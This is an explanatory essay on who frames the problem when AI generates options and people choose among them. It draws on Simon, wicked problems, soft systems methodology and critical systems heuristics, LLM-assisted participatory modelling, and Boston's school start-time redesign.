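# Who Defines the Problem When AI Generates the Options and People Choose

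## How people and machines share a decision

Decision support is any system that informs or proposes a decision that a person or body formally makes. Examples include a spreadsheet of last month's sales, a program that ranks hospital patients by risk of readmission, and a chatbot that drafts three versions of a school budget for the governors to vote on. The idea took shape in business schools around 1970. Companies were using computers for payroll and stock records, but managers still made decisions much as they had before. In *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, Gorry and Morton (1971) argued that this was because the people building the systems had not first worked out what kinds of decisions managers make, or which parts of them a computer could help with.

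In 1960 Herbert Simon, the American social scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, divided a decision into three stages. *Intelligence*, a word he borrowed from the military, is the search for conditions that call for a decision. *Design* is inventing and analysing possible courses of action, and *choice* is selecting one of them. Simon matched the stages to three questions that the philosopher John Dewey had posed in 1910: What is the problem? What are the alternatives? Which is best? Pomerol and Adam (2008) present the model with a fourth stage, review, in *Understanding the Legacy of Herbert Simon to Decision Support Systems*. In practice the stages nest, so one stage can contain a smaller decision. For example, a firm designing a product may discover that it does not know what a rival charges and go back to gathering facts, which involves a small problem, options and a choice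 of its own.

All three stages can run without a person. In an example from Gorry and Morton, the system finds a problem when the stock of a part falls below a set level, a formula gives the quantity to order, and the order goes out. They called such decisions structured. They called decisions about mergers and new products unstructured, and expected the manager to supply the judgement and work out what the problem was. They also expected the line between the two kinds to move, since reordering stock had itself been the job of a well-paid middle manager until someone found rules that did better on average. Even so, people had done the first stage of the reordering decision once, in advance, when they decided to guard against running out of parts and chose the stock level that would trigger an order. In 1987 *Decision Making and Problem Solving*, a report on the state of the field, listed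 agenda setting among the areas of high potential for research on combining human thinking with intelligent machines.

Two people can do that first stage differently without noticing. Simon ran into this in Milwaukee in 1934–5, as he recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978). The school board and the public works department ran the city's playgrounds together. Their heads seemed to agree on the aims of the programme and neither was out to build an empire, yet they quarrelled constantly over how to split the money between maintenance and play supervision. To the public works official a playground was a green oasis in a crowded city. To the recreation official it was a place where children played with adults to help and guide them. Years later Simon and a colleague looked at how executives had read a casebook description of a troubled company.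 Those from sales and accounting saw a sales problem, and those from manufacturing saw a problem of internal organisation. (Planners call a problem wicked when, among other difficulties, the parties cannot settle on any one statement of it.)

### Three forms of generate-and-select

Much AI decision support now follows a pattern called *generate-and-select*, in which a machine produces candidate solutions and people choose among them. The candidates that reach those people are the *option set*, and the person or body that makes the final choice is the *selector*. In Simon's terms, the machine does most of the design and the selector does the choosing, but it is less clear who does the intelligence.

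Suppose a city wants a new bus timetable. A search algorithm generates several thousand candidates, computes the running cost and average wait for each, discards the poor ones, slightly alters the rest, and repeats. The transport committee might then see forty timetables. Each is *Pareto-efficient* among the timetables tried, which means that no other is at least as good on every stated objective and better on at least one. Walking distance isn't a stated objective, so the algorithm discards a timetable that spares hospital night staff a long walk in the dark if another has a slightly lower cost and a slightly shorter average wait, and the committee never sees it.

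The people who build such a search also simplify the problem so that a computer can solve it. Simon gave an example from his own work on factories, where a firm wants to keep production and employment steady without paying too much to hold stock. The full problem required too much computation, so Simon and his co-workers assumed that all the costs were quadratic, meaning that each rises roughly with the square of the distance from some ideal level. Under that assumption, the best decision rule is linear and easy to calculate, and it depends on uncertain future sales only through their expected value. The result is optimal for the simplified problem but satisfactory at best for the real one.

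A search also has to stop somewhere. Simon argues that people stop by *satisficing*, which means they form an idea of how good an option they should find and take the first one that meets that standard. They raise the standard when good options are plentiful and lower it when they are scarce. A computer search needs a stopping rule too, even if it is only a time limit, and whoever sets the limit affects how many unusual plans the search can find.

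A predictive model learns from past records to estimate some quantity, the *target variable*, for each new case, and the system sorts the cases by this estimate. A loan officer, doctor or judge then decides what to do. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human-AI collaboration, describes models that inform people in this way as the dominant arrangement for human-AI decisions, particularly in medicine, finance and criminal justice. The ranked list serves as a set of options, because each place on it is in effect a proposal about who should get attention first.

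The complaint that starts a project seldom makes clear what the model should predict. A phone company that wants to lose fewer customers could predict who will leave (classification), predict when each customer will leave (survival analysis), or group customers who behave alike (clustering), and each choice would lead it to act differently. *From Business Problems to AI Solutions* (Trabelsi, Benzarti and colleagues, 2026) reviews 18 published approaches to turning a business problem into a machine-learning specification. Most include the learning task or algorithm in their output, but only four give even partial guidance on how to derive it, and none gives systematic guidance, so practitioners rely on intuition. The paper is a narrative review of a small and mixed literature, but two of its authors scored six of the approaches separately and agreed completely on this point.

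A user's request to a language model for options usually covers only some of the terms of the decision, even though the user appears to set them all. Jain (2026) warns in *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* that a fluent recommendation can hide the goals, constraints and assumptions behind it, leaving the user to uncover them. In Jain's invented example, a physics teacher asks an assistant for practice questions on Newton's third law and sets a target of 80 per cent accuracy on routine exercises. The student reaches 85 per cent but still cannot explain why the forces are equal and opposite, or apply the idea to swimming. The teacher had identified the right problem but chosen a poor *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for an objective that is hard to measure.

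In all three forms, people make at least five kinds of decision before any output appears. The entries below add plausible details to the examples.

| Decision made beforehand | Search algorithm: bus timetable | Predictive score: departing customers | Language model: physics practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Which timetable should replace the present one? | Which customers will cancel within three months? | Which exercises should this student do next? |
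| Objectives | Low running cost, short average wait | Accurate predictions, in the hope of fewer cancellations | 80 per cent accuracy on routine exercises |
| Constraints | Size of the fleet, drivers' hours, existing stops | Privacy law, staff time for 500 phone calls | The topic, the length of a lesson |
| Data | Last year's ticket sales | Records of past customers, with a definition of "cancelled" | The teacher's request, the text used to train the model |
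| Stopping rule | A fixed number of rounds | Training ends when errors on held-back cases stop falling; the list ends at 500 names | The number of exercises requested |

Some of these decisions matter more than they seem to. Ticket sales cover only the people who caught a bus, so anyone who gave up waiting and bought a car is missing from the city's data. Different people also make different decisions. In the city, a transport office and a software supplier might make them. With the language model, the user makes some, the developer made others in training, and a few are made by default. For example, a user who asks for "some ideas" doesn't say how many, but the model still returns a definite number.

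### An everyday case, and some vocabulary

A family of four asks an assistant to find cheaper holidays. It suggests six, all good value, and the parents pick the best, a cottage two hours' drive away that saves them £700 on last year. But the family had been bothered by how little they saw each other, though they had not put it that way. One parent works most Saturdays and the elder child has swimming on Sundays. The new holiday is the same length as the old one. Swapping the Saturday shift would have helped more, and spending the usual holiday money on two weeks of unpaid leave at home might have too. Neither is a cheaper holiday, so a longer search for cheaper holidays would not have found them.

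The assistant answered the request well, and the parents chose sensibly from the options they saw. The £700 might have let the parent drop a few shifts, and then the cheap cottage would have helped. An assistant may also ask what a family wants from a holiday before suggesting any, depending on how the request is worded and how the developer trained it.

Most of the recurring terms in this subject apply to the family's choice of holiday. *Problem framing* means deciding what is wrong, for whom, what may change and what to take as fixed; the family framed their problem as a matter of price. Treating the Saturday shift as outside the assistant's task was a *boundary judgement*, a decision about which people, facts and effects count as part of the problem. Time together was their *fundamental objective*, something they wanted for its own sake in the decision at hand. A cheap holiday was at most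 a *means objective*, which people want only because it helps to achieve a fundamental one. Price per night is a *criterion*, a stated standard for comparing options. If the four of them had disagreed about what was wrong, they might have benefited from a *problem structuring method*, a procedure that helps a group with differing views agree on what problem to work on. And if a booking company's rankings determined which six holidays came up, the company had some *agenda power*, which is influence over an outcome gained by deciding which questions or options go forward.

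The central question is how much of a decision has been settled before the selector sees any options, and who settled it. The parents settled much of theirs themselves, in one sentence they typed to an assistant. A transport committee looking at forty timetables may never have met the people who settled much of its decision.

### Research that starts from a given goal

Most experiments on human-AI teams begin after the problem has been defined. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) collected 54 of them from 53 papers. The most common goal was to win a game (20 papers), followed by classifying objects (16). In 18 studies, the human made the final decision by accepting or rejecting the AI's recommendation. In 52 studies, people did "defined problem-solving", which has a predetermined or conclusive answer. No study involved negotiation, because the humans and the AI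 never deliberately held opposing views.

In 29 studies, people also worked on problems without a predetermined answer, such as planning. A few teams had goals as open as designing a new fitness app, but even they worked from a brief. The search covered papers up to April 2025 that used the phrase "human-AI team", so these figures are limited evidence of how hospitals or banks set their goals in practice. Experimenters also have a reasonable motive for fixing the goal, since it is hard to score participants without one.

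The theory can be built the same way. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, start from a yes/no fact X, for instance whether a patient's tissue shows a certain disease. The doctor gives a judgement H, the AI gives a judgement A, and some combination of the two yields a final decision F. The pair achieves synergy when F is right more often than either party alone:

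Pr(F = X) > Pr(H = X) and Pr(F = X) > Pr(A = X).

They then show that synergy depends on each party's ability to catch the other's errors, and they test the account on seven clinical case studies. This is a useful result about accuracy, but X is set first. If the more pressing question was whether the patient wanted treatment at all, a doctor and an AI could get X exactly right and still miss it.

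Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, criticize most current work for treating the combining of humans and AI as an engineering problem of interpretability, trust and interfaces. They want designers to also ask how clearly anyone can specify the decision problem, whether the people who make the decision and those subject to it agree on what a good solution would be, and how well the formulation matches the real problem.

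Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) claim in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* that no agentic system, meaning one that plans, uses tools and revises its work over many steps, frames the problem it is solving. That may be too absolute. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), written about AI-assisted research in information theory, distinguishes three degrees of AI involvement in framing a problem. A problem is human-formulated if the system receives it in enough detail that it only has to look for a solution. It is AI-refined if a person supplies a broad objective or a first question and the system proposes a reformulation that materially changes the direction of the work. It is AI-originated only if the system, with no more than general guidance about the field, identifies the question and gives a substantive account of why it matters before anyone selects it. The family's search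 for a cottage was human-formulated. It would have been AI-refined if the assistant had replied that a free Saturday might do more for them than a cheap week away, and they had taken up the idea.

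## What counts as a problem, and how groups agree on one

A problem is a gap between a situation and what somebody wants it to be. Rain on a Saturday is a problem for a couple who plan to marry in a field that day, but it solves one for the farmer next door, whose barley is dying for lack of water. Someone who says "the problem is the waiting list" therefore still has to specify who minds about the list and what they would rather have. *When humans and large language models collaborate, problem-finding illuminates* (Sabbah and Li, 2025) reports that researchers have never agreed on what a problem is, and that they use at least 13 terms for the work of finding one. But defining a problem as a gap has the advantage of showing that people can solve it by changing either the situation or what they want from it.

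### Wicked problems, messes and the error of the third kind

Some problems are easy to state. In chess, each player wants to checkmate the other, and anyone who knows the rules can tell when that has happened. In 1973 Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and planning at Berkeley, called such problems *tame* and contrasted them with the *wicked* problems of social policy. The philosopher C. West Churchman had used the word "wicked" in a 1967 editorial, where he credited Rittel with the idea. Churchman thought the word apt because the proposed solutions often turn out worse than the symptoms.

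Rittel and Webber listed ten properties of wicked problems. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation and no rule for when to stop working on it. Its solutions are better or worse rather than true or false, and there is no immediate or final test of them. Nobody can list all the possible solutions or permitted moves. Each problem is essentially unique, and each may be a symptom of another. Planners can't use trial and error, because a city that has driven a motorway through a neighbourhood can't remove it to see whether another route would have been better. They also have no right to be wrong, since they answer for what their plans do to people. Most important here, people can explain a wicked problem in several ways, and the explanation they pick determines what they do about it. A council that attributes rough sleeping to a shortage of cheap flats will build flats, while one that attributes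 it to addiction will pay for treatment.

A wicked problem has no list of permitted moves, no way to score candidates and no stopping rule, so the people who set up a computer search must first replace it with a tame problem that has all three. Often this is unavoidable, because a city, for example, needs a bus timetable by September. But even when they do it well, the committee chooses among answers to the tame problem rather than the original one.

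Russell Ackoff, an American pioneer of operations research (the use of mathematics to improve how organisations run), pointed out that problems interact, and he called a system of interacting problems a *mess*. For example, a hospital short of beds sends patients home sooner, some come back sicker through the emergency department, and ambulances queue outside. The manager in charge of discharges can meet every target while the hospital as a whole gets worse.

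Statisticians distinguish two kinds of error, detecting an effect that isn't there and missing one that is. In 1974 Ian Mitroff and Tom Featheringham wrote of an *error of the third kind*, which HR Exchange Network's *Don't Solve the Wrong Problems Precisely!* defines as solving the wrong problem precisely. The article traces all serious management errors to it and blames management books for implying that managers already know what their important problems are, such as how to downsize most efficiently. "All" is surely too strong, since firms also fail at the right problem through bad luck or bad work. The error is also hard to recognize. In 1988 the policy scholar William Dunn asked how anyone can tell an approximate solution to the right problem from an exact solution to the wrong one. If problems have owners, the answer depends partly on whose problem one means.

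### The slow lifts

The usual illustration is a story about lifts that Ackoff told in a 1999 book. *Ackoff's lift and Rory Sutherland's fantasy…* (Benjamin, 2020) reproduces the passage. The tenants of a large office building complained about the lifts. Consultants found that the average wait was too long, and considered adding lifts, fitting faster ones and controlling them by computer. None of these was suitable, and the engineers declared the problem unsolvable. A young psychologist in the building's personnel department thought the people waiting were bored, and suggested putting mirrors in the lobbies. The complaints stopped, and some tenants congratulated the management on the better service.

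The story is poorly documented, its versions disagree, and none of them names the building. On 99% Invisible's *Queue Theory and Design*, the MIT queueing researcher Richard Larson credits a research aide who was sent to New York by Ackoff in the 1950s, put mirrors in an "experimental building" and watched for a month. Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare date the event to 1955 and credit a consultant friend of Ackoff. Sasser and colleagues, who write on service management, tell the story about a hotel group. *What you hate about waiting in line isn't the wait at all*, a Washington Post article republished by The Durango Herald, credits an employee of a Manhattan office building and adds that it isn't clear whether the story is real or a parable. The computer controls in Ackoff's version also seem out of place in the 1950s, when, as Larson points out, many lifts still had human operators.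 The premise has better support than the story, since the Post article cites research that found that people with nothing to do perceive a wait as longer than people with something to read or watch.

Slow lifts are barely a wicked problem. The manager can judge success fairly well by counting complaints, and can take the mirrors down if they don't work. But as with wicked problems, the explanation (slow machinery or boredom) determined the remedy. The problem looks more like a mess if one asks why everybody wants a lift at nine o'clock. If a firm on the tenth floor let its staff start at half past nine, everyone else would have a shorter wait.

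The engineers made an error of the third kind, but only from the manager's point of view. The manager wanted the tenants to stop complaining and stay, and the mirrors achieved that. In Larson's version, though, the delays did not change. For a tenant who is still late for a nine o'clock meeting, or somebody in a wheelchair who can't take the stairs, the engineers had been working on the right problem and gave up on it.

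A computer search through lift designs would not have found the mirrors, just as the search for cheaper holidays did not find the free Saturday. A language model might well suggest mirrors, but this story probably appears many times in its training text.

### Soft systems methodology, step by step

Jonathan Rosenhead, a British operations researcher, complained in *What's the Problem?* (1996) that his field's traditional techniques gave remarkably little help in deciding what the problem is. He was introducing problem structuring methods to a wider audience. These methods can leave a group with either a well-defined project for the traditional techniques or a clear enough view of the situation to agree on what to do.

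Peter Checkland and colleagues at Lancaster University developed *soft systems methodology*, one of the most widely used of these methods, in research that began in 1969. They had found that systems engineering, which starts from a known goal, failed in management situations where people disagreed about the goal. The method's classic form has seven stages, and users go back and forth among them. As an invented example, a hospital has 1,200 people waiting for hip and knee replacements. Each month 100 more join the list and the surgeons operate on 90, so the list grows by ten.

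The first two stages are for finding out about the situation before anyone defines the problem. A facilitator talks to surgeons, nurses, family doctors, managers and patients, and draws a *rich picture*, a large informal cartoon showing the people, queues, worries and quarrels on one sheet. In this one, a surgeon stands in an empty operating theatre because the patient has a cold, a manager stares at a graph, and a woman who joined the list in March wonders whether she still wants the operation.

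The group then writes *root definitions*. Each one describes, in a sentence, a system that somebody thinks is relevant, often in the form "do P, by means of Q, in order to achieve R". The system doesn't have to exist. The hospital's surgical manager writes, "A system to operate on the patients on the list, by scheduling staff and theatres better, in order to keep waits below 18 weeks." A physiotherapist writes, "A system to relieve people's painful joints, by agreeing a treatment with each of them, in order that they can do the things they want to do."

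In 1975 David Smyth, a researcher in Checkland's department, noticed that the method worked best when root definitions contained six elements, whose initials spell CATWOE: customers, actors, transformation, worldview (*Weltanschauung*), owner and environmental constraints. The owner is whoever could stop the activity, and the constraints are what the definition takes as given. The table applies the checklist to the two definitions and adds what each would require of a machine.

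| | Manager's definition | Physiotherapist's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Patients on the list | Anyone with a painful hip or knee |
| Actors | Surgeons, theatre staff, schedulers | Family doctors, physiotherapists, surgeons, the patients themselves |
| Transformation | People waiting for surgery become people who have had it | People held back by pain become people who can do what they want |
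| Worldview | Demand for surgery is fixed, so a long list means poor use of theatres | Surgery is one treatment among several, and some patients would prefer another |
| Owner | Hospital board | Regional health authority |
| Environmental constraints | Referrals, number of theatres, the 18-week limit | Total budget, clinical guidelines |
| Options a machine would generate | Theatre timetables | Treatment plans for each patient |
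| Target variable | Length of each operation | Mobility a year after each treatment |
| Criterion | Weeks waited | How many patients can do what they said they wanted to |

Next the group turns each definition into a *conceptual model*, a diagram of the few activities that such a system would need, with arrows showing which depend on which. In the manager's model, staff check that each patient is fit for surgery, estimate how long the operation will take, assign a slot, operate, and monitor cancellations. In the physiotherapist's model, staff ask patients what they would like to be able to do, explain the treatments, agree on one with them, provide it, and ask again six months later. Checkland intended people to compare such models with the real hospital, not to treat them as descriptions of it.

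In the comparison, the group asks whether anyone now does each activity, who does it, and how they know whether it is going well. Nobody does the physiotherapist's first activity, asking patients what they want to be able to do. The family doctor assumes that the surgeon will ask, and the surgeon assumes that the family doctor already has. Using the manager's model, the group finds that the theatres are empty on Friday afternoons. The group then looks for changes that make sense given the models and that people in this hospital would tolerate, and carries them out. The manager and the physiotherapist don't have to agree on what the list means. Checkland sought an *accommodation*, an arrangement that people with conflicting interests can live with.

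Suppose the hospital had skipped all this and bought scheduling software based on the manager's definition. The software treats the 100 new patients a month as fixed. Its best timetable uses the Friday gaps to raise the number of operations from 90 a month to 105, so the list shrinks by five a month. But suppose also that 20 of every 100 new patients would choose physiotherapy if someone explained it to them. Then only 80 would join the list, and it would shrink by ten a month even with the original 90 operations. The scheduling software can't find this option because it can change only the timetable. Likewise, a system that proposes treatment plans wouldn't find the empty theatres. A board that had seen both definitions could explain physiotherapy to patients and fill the Friday gaps, and the list would shrink by 25 a month.

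Critics found the seven stages too linear, and Checkland later called the early version "rather bald". He reduced the stages to four activities: finding out about the situation, making models, using them to debate, and acting. He also added a study of the culture and politics of the place, because he thought a group's history shapes what its members notice and how they judge it.

### Cognitive maps and strategic choice

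In *strategic options development and analysis* (SODA), which Colin Eden and Fran Ackermann developed, an interviewer asks each person what they believe leads to what and draws the answers as a *cognitive map* of short phrases joined by arrows. A surgeon's map might run from "patients arrive unfit" to "late cancellations" to "empty theatres". The facilitator then merges the individual maps and projects the combined map on a screen, where the group argues over and changes it.

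A merged map can show things that nobody's own map contained. The surgeon knows that unfit patients cause cancellations, the manager knows that cancellations lengthen the wait, and the physiotherapist knows that patients who wait lose muscle and become less fit. Together these beliefs form a loop. The arrows also lead forward to the ends people care about, which are the starting point of Ralph Keeney's *value-focused thinking*. Participants can often type their contributions anonymously, so a manager can drop a position without anyone seeing whose it was.

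John Friend and Allen Hickling's *strategic choice approach* suits a group that must decide soon while much is still uncertain. The group lists its decision areas, meaning choices that affect one another, and gives each a few options. The hospital might have three, with two options each: whether to operate on Saturdays, whether to put a physiotherapy clinic in the hospital or in family doctors' surgeries, and whether to buy scheduling software now or next year. That makes eight combinations, but two are impossible if a clinic in the hospital would need the rooms where Saturday's patients recover.

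The group then asks what makes it hard to choose among the other six. More research may help if the doubt is about facts, but the group needs to talk to the board if it is about values, and to other people if it is about their plans. The group ends with a package of actions to take now and choices to leave open. This is a small version of generate-and-select, done on paper. A computer could list the combinations faster, but somebody still has to think of the clinic as one of the choices.

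### Whether the methods work, and for whom

Mingers and Rosenhead reviewed the applications of these methods published up to 1998 and found 51, in areas including hospital outpatient services, livestock management in Nepal and the design of a parliamentary briefing system. Proches and Bodhanya later applied soft systems methodology in the sugar industry, where relations between business partners improved.

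Such reports are good evidence that groups can use the methods, but weak evidence that groups do better with them. People seldom write up workshops that collapse. There is also rarely anything to compare the results with, since the hospital has only one waiting list and can't repeat the year without the workshop. It is easy to ask participants whether the workshop helped, but a group can be pleased with a meeting, agree fully, and still be wrong. Almost fifty years after the first of these methods appeared, researchers still disagree about how far the methods achieve what their advocates claim.

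In 1982 the British systems theorist Michael C. Jackson raised a more political objection, that soft methods tend to serve people who already have power. A senior manager usually has to pay for the workshop, release staff to attend it and carry out the decisions made there. Debate among unequal people is also less open than it looks, because a nurse who contradicts the medical director still has to work with the director afterwards. Consultants can make this worse without meaning to. According to *Problem Defining and the Consulting Process*, they often leave it implicit what or who defines the problem. In the invented hospital, the board could commission the exercise and not invite the physiotherapist.

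Checkland replied that the methodology is a process, which people can use for radical ends as well as conservative ones. Others built in safeguards. Eden and Ackermann hold that facilitators should get groups to discuss power and politics openly, and SODA's anonymous contributions partly solve the nurse's difficulty. Rosenhead wanted the work to proceed from the bottom up as far as possible. These points are a fair answer to the charge that the methods must favour whoever commissions them, but they leave open whether the methods usually do. A manager who picks the facilitator and the participants keeps a good deal of control over what the group will call the problem. Werner Ulrich's *critical systems heuristics*, a set of questions about who has a say and who ought to, directly addresses the choice of participants.

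Even a genuine agreement may not last if the sponsor keeps steering. A four-year study of a collaboration among public, private and voluntary bodies found that government steering undermined it, and the national initiative it belonged to collapsed. In *The Wickedness of Rittel and Webber's Dilemmas*, Vermaas argues that wicked problems grow out of the way institutions work, so no better framework or method can resolve them. On this view, officials should treat public opposition as a chance to learn. For the hospital, that might mean talking to the patients picketing the board meeting.

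### Language models in problem structuring

Much of the work in these methods is reading, interviewing and drawing diagrams, and language models can do some of it quickly. Yearworth (2025), in *Machine learning processes relevant to the development of a Problem Structuring Platform*, proposes a system that combines a program for sorting documents with a language model. The program would sort a very large number of documents by topic to help build a preliminary causal map, and the language model would supply general knowledge about the situation. Built-in guidance would let participants run the process themselves, which might allow much larger groups, though the paper reports no results. A ready-made map would save days of interviews, but it would start from what the organisation has written down, whereas SODA starts from what each participant believes. A hospital's files, for example, probably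 contain a great deal about how operating theatres are used and little about what patients hoped to do after the operation.

*Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025) suggests similar uses for people who build simulations of many interacting individuals. A language model might summarise research from several disciplines, talk with stakeholders to collect their goals and constraints, or generate scenarios that help make the question more precise. The paper advises modellers to check the results with stakeholders and experts.

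A language model may help people frame problems. Sabbah and Li point out that people can consider only a few possibilities at once, impose unnecessary constraints on themselves, look for confirmation of what they already think, and rush towards solutions, as the engineers in the lift story did. A language model can easily give them many alternative framings. It also has biases, makes things up and handles loosely structured problems less well, so Sabbah and Li want a structured collaboration in which people keep the judgement. They illustrate it with one case from product development and one from social innovation, but their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure whether anyone found a better problem.

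Operations researchers seem to have applied generative AI mostly to problems that somebody has already stated. Zhou and Sheu (2025), in *The use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) in operations research*, sort the applications under mathematical programming and optimisation, stochastic systems, and a broad heading that covers topics from simulation to game theory and risk management. Problem structuring has no heading of its own, though strategic analysis comes close.

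The most detailed test so far concerns *participatory modelling*, in which stakeholders help build a formal model of a problem. According to *How to build a campfire?* (2026), traditional models of energy systems often favour expert knowledge and give local people little input, which makes the models worse. But people who aren't modellers describe their problems in ordinary language, and turning that into equations takes a long time. In *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty*, Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) use a language model to produce the first draft.

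They also summarise an earlier experiment by Ali and colleagues, who asked 76 students to create conceptual models with one of two language models, in one of three subject areas. The students found the tools fast and creative but weak on accuracy, reliability and continuity, and sensitive to how requests were worded. They rated the experience as moderate. Students worked differently with each language model, so the choice of tool may affect how a group structures its problem.

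Pei and colleagues' procedure has four steps. The researcher gives the language model the stakeholders' description and asks for a formal model. The researcher then asks it to set out the problem from several parties' perspectives, to combine these into a single model, and to write that model as a computer program. People check the output at each step and send corrections until they are satisfied.

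The team tried this with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant, which newer models have since overtaken, on two hypothetical problems. One is a standard exercise about a town that pollutes its lake:

Xₜ₊₁ = Xₜ + aₜ + Xₜ^q / (1 + Xₜ^q) − bXₜ + εₜ

Here Xₜ is the pollution in the lake in year t, aₜ is what the town adds, b is the proportion the lake removes naturally, and εₜ is a random natural inflow. The fraction is the pollution the lake recycles into its own water, and q controls how sharply this rises. Above a threshold, recycling exceeds removal and the damage becomes irreversible. With the study's settings of b = 0.42 and q = 2, the threshold is about 0.54. The town wants the most economic benefit it can get without crossing the threshold. The benefit is proportional to the pollution emitted, with later years counting for less. The objective gives no weight to a cleaner lake, so if two plans both keep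 the lake safely below the threshold, the one that emits more every year always scores higher.

In the other problem, a wind-power producer bids against four rivals to sell electricity for each hour of the next day, without knowing how hard the wind will blow. The team ran this problem with both a full description and a brief one that left out many details. They ran each of the three versions four times. The table gives the average number of corrections each step needed.

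| Step | Lake, full description | Market, full description | Market, brief description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal model | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4.5 |
| Several perspectives | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Combined model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Computer program | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

With the full market description, the first answer contained on average 28 of the 29 components that the team was looking for, compared with eight with the brief description. Even the objective was missing with the brief description, presumably because it left out the penalty for delivering less power than promised, which the producer has to subtract from its revenue. The programs also had mistakes. In the lake problem, for example, the code searched for the threshold in the wrong range of values. After corrections, the programs passed their tests, and the lake simulations matched the standard one apart from random variation.

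The procedure can therefore turn a clear description into a working model in a few rounds. The study shows much less about how to find the problem in the first place, because no stakeholders took part and the researchers had written a reference version of each problem beforehand. They corrected the language model until its answers were consistent with that version. In the terms of *From Formulation to Articulation*, both problems were human-formulated. None of this work from 2025 and 2026 gave a language model to a group of people who disagreed and compared the result with what they achieved without one.

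The procedure lets the language model suggest whose perspectives to include, which could help a group that had forgotten somebody. In the experiments, though, Pei and colleagues fixed two perspectives in advance so that they could compare the runs. For the lake, these were the local community and the environmental regulator. The resulting model treats the local community as industry and agriculture seeking economic benefits from activities that pollute. Residents who swim or fish therefore depend on the regulator's perspective to cover their interests.

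The researchers also rejected some additions that a real group might have wanted to discuss. They preferred the Instant version of ChatGPT 5.2 to the slower Thinking version partly because Thinking kept adding components that the description didn't mention. In the brief market case, they rejected an answer because it allowed for long-term shifts in quantities that the reference version held constant. That was right for a controlled test, but a company considering a decades-long investment in wind power might have found that suggestion the most useful one.

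## Who is given a say in defining the problem

In the lake exercise, the researchers relied on the regulator to represent residents who swim or fish. That was a boundary judgement about whose interests count as part of the problem. Anyone who states a problem makes several such judgements, often without noticing. An engineer who calls a road congested has considered the interests of drivers, but may not have considered those of the people who live beside it.

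Churchman, the philosopher who wrote about wicked problems, held that people choose the limits of a problem rather than discover them, and that the choice is partly moral because it settles whose gains and losses count. He wanted planners to keep widening those limits. That task can never be finished, so Werner Ulrich, a Swiss social scientist, looked for something people could do instead. According to HZ University of Applied Sciences' *Critical Systems Heuristics*, he turned Churchman's ideas into a practical method in a 1983 book.

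Ulrich separates the people *involved* in a decision, who can influence it, from those who are only *affected* by it and have to live with the result. When a city reorganizes its school day, a head teacher is usually both involved and affected. A software supplier is involved but barely affected, while a four-year-old has to live with the new schedule and has little influence over it.

Moving a boundary also changes which facts are relevant. The price of after-school care is irrelevant to a school timetable if the district counts only its own spending, but it may be one of the most important facts if the district also counts parents' spending. In *A Brief Introduction to Critical Systems Heuristics (CSH)*, Ulrich therefore wants people to examine facts, values and boundaries together, and to ask how each would change if the other two did.

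### Twelve questions, asked twice

Critical systems heuristics is a checklist of twelve questions in four groups: motivation (whom the plan is for), power (who controls it), knowledge (whose expertise it relies on) and legitimacy (how it is accountable to people who had no part in it). In each group, the first question is about a person or party, the second is about that party's concerns, and the third is about a likely source of difficulty. The motivation questions, for instance, are who benefits, what the purpose is, and how anyone would tell that things had improved.

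People answer each of Ulrich's questions twice, once for how things are and once for how they ought to be. A difference between the two answers shows a boundary that is still in dispute. Soft systems methodology also brings out different views of a situation, but Ulrich asks directly who has the power to make one view count.

They are also meant for people with no technical training. Ulrich's example is a plan to bring new farming methods to a poor district of Guyana. A villager who doubts the plan can ask who in the district has the means and skills to use the new methods, without having to out-argue the agronomists about yields. The agronomists' training gives them no special authority on that question.

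### Boston's school start times

Dimitris Bertsimas of MIT and two doctoral students, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, won a 2017 competition held by Boston's public school district to find a better way to plan its buses. Their routes removed about 50 buses and saved an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year, according to law professor Ellen Goodman's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019). The district then asked for help with the harder problem of when each school should start.

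Boston's 125 schools started at roughly 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30, which let one bus serve three schools in a morning instead of one. The arrangement suited few people. *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) reports that 73 per cent of secondary students began at or before 8:00, which paediatricians consider too early for teenagers, and that a third of elementary pupils didn't get out until 4:10, with some walking home in the dark.

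The district held 17 community meetings and surveyed parents and staff, receiving more than 10,000 responses. The most popular start time was between 8:00 and 8:30, and parents ranked start times around the middle of the factors that mattered in choosing a school. But the survey mostly collected preferences that the bus schedule could not accommodate together. In the Bay State Banner's *BPS start time process showed little respect for parents, students*, parents and students working with the Boston Education Justice Alliance complained that the district had asked families about later starts for high schools but never about earlier starts for elementary schools.

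Ito's *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* lists the goals that officials and the MIT team gave the search. High schools should start later and elementary schools finish earlier. The schedule should be fairer to lower-income families and give some priority to special education, and all of this should cost no more than before and preferably less. The district's operations chief spoke of 1.8 octodecillion possible arrangements, about the number produced by giving each of 120 schools a choice of three start times (3¹²⁰ ≈ 1.8 × 10⁵⁷). None of these arrangements includes a free after-school place, so a computer could not find one by trying more of them.

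The School Committee approved the new policy on 6 December 2017, and families saw the list of new start times the next day. By WBUR's count, 105 of the 125 schools would start at a different time. *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization* (2024) reports a median change of an hour. Seventeen schools, most of them for younger children, would open at least two hours earlier, and five would open at least two hours later. The plan did very well on the district's own measures. It would raise the share of secondary students starting after 8:00 from 27 per cent to 94 and cut the share of elementary pupils dismissed after 4:00 from 33 per cent to 15.

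Within two weeks a petition had nearly 9,000 signatures. One father told WBUR that his five-year-old would spend 11 hours a day at school, because lessons would end at 1:55 and both parents worked. Other parents worried about sleep, sports coaches with day jobs, and children at different schools on different buses. Michelle Wu, then president of the city council, said no school's schedule should have to move by more than an hour from one year to the next.

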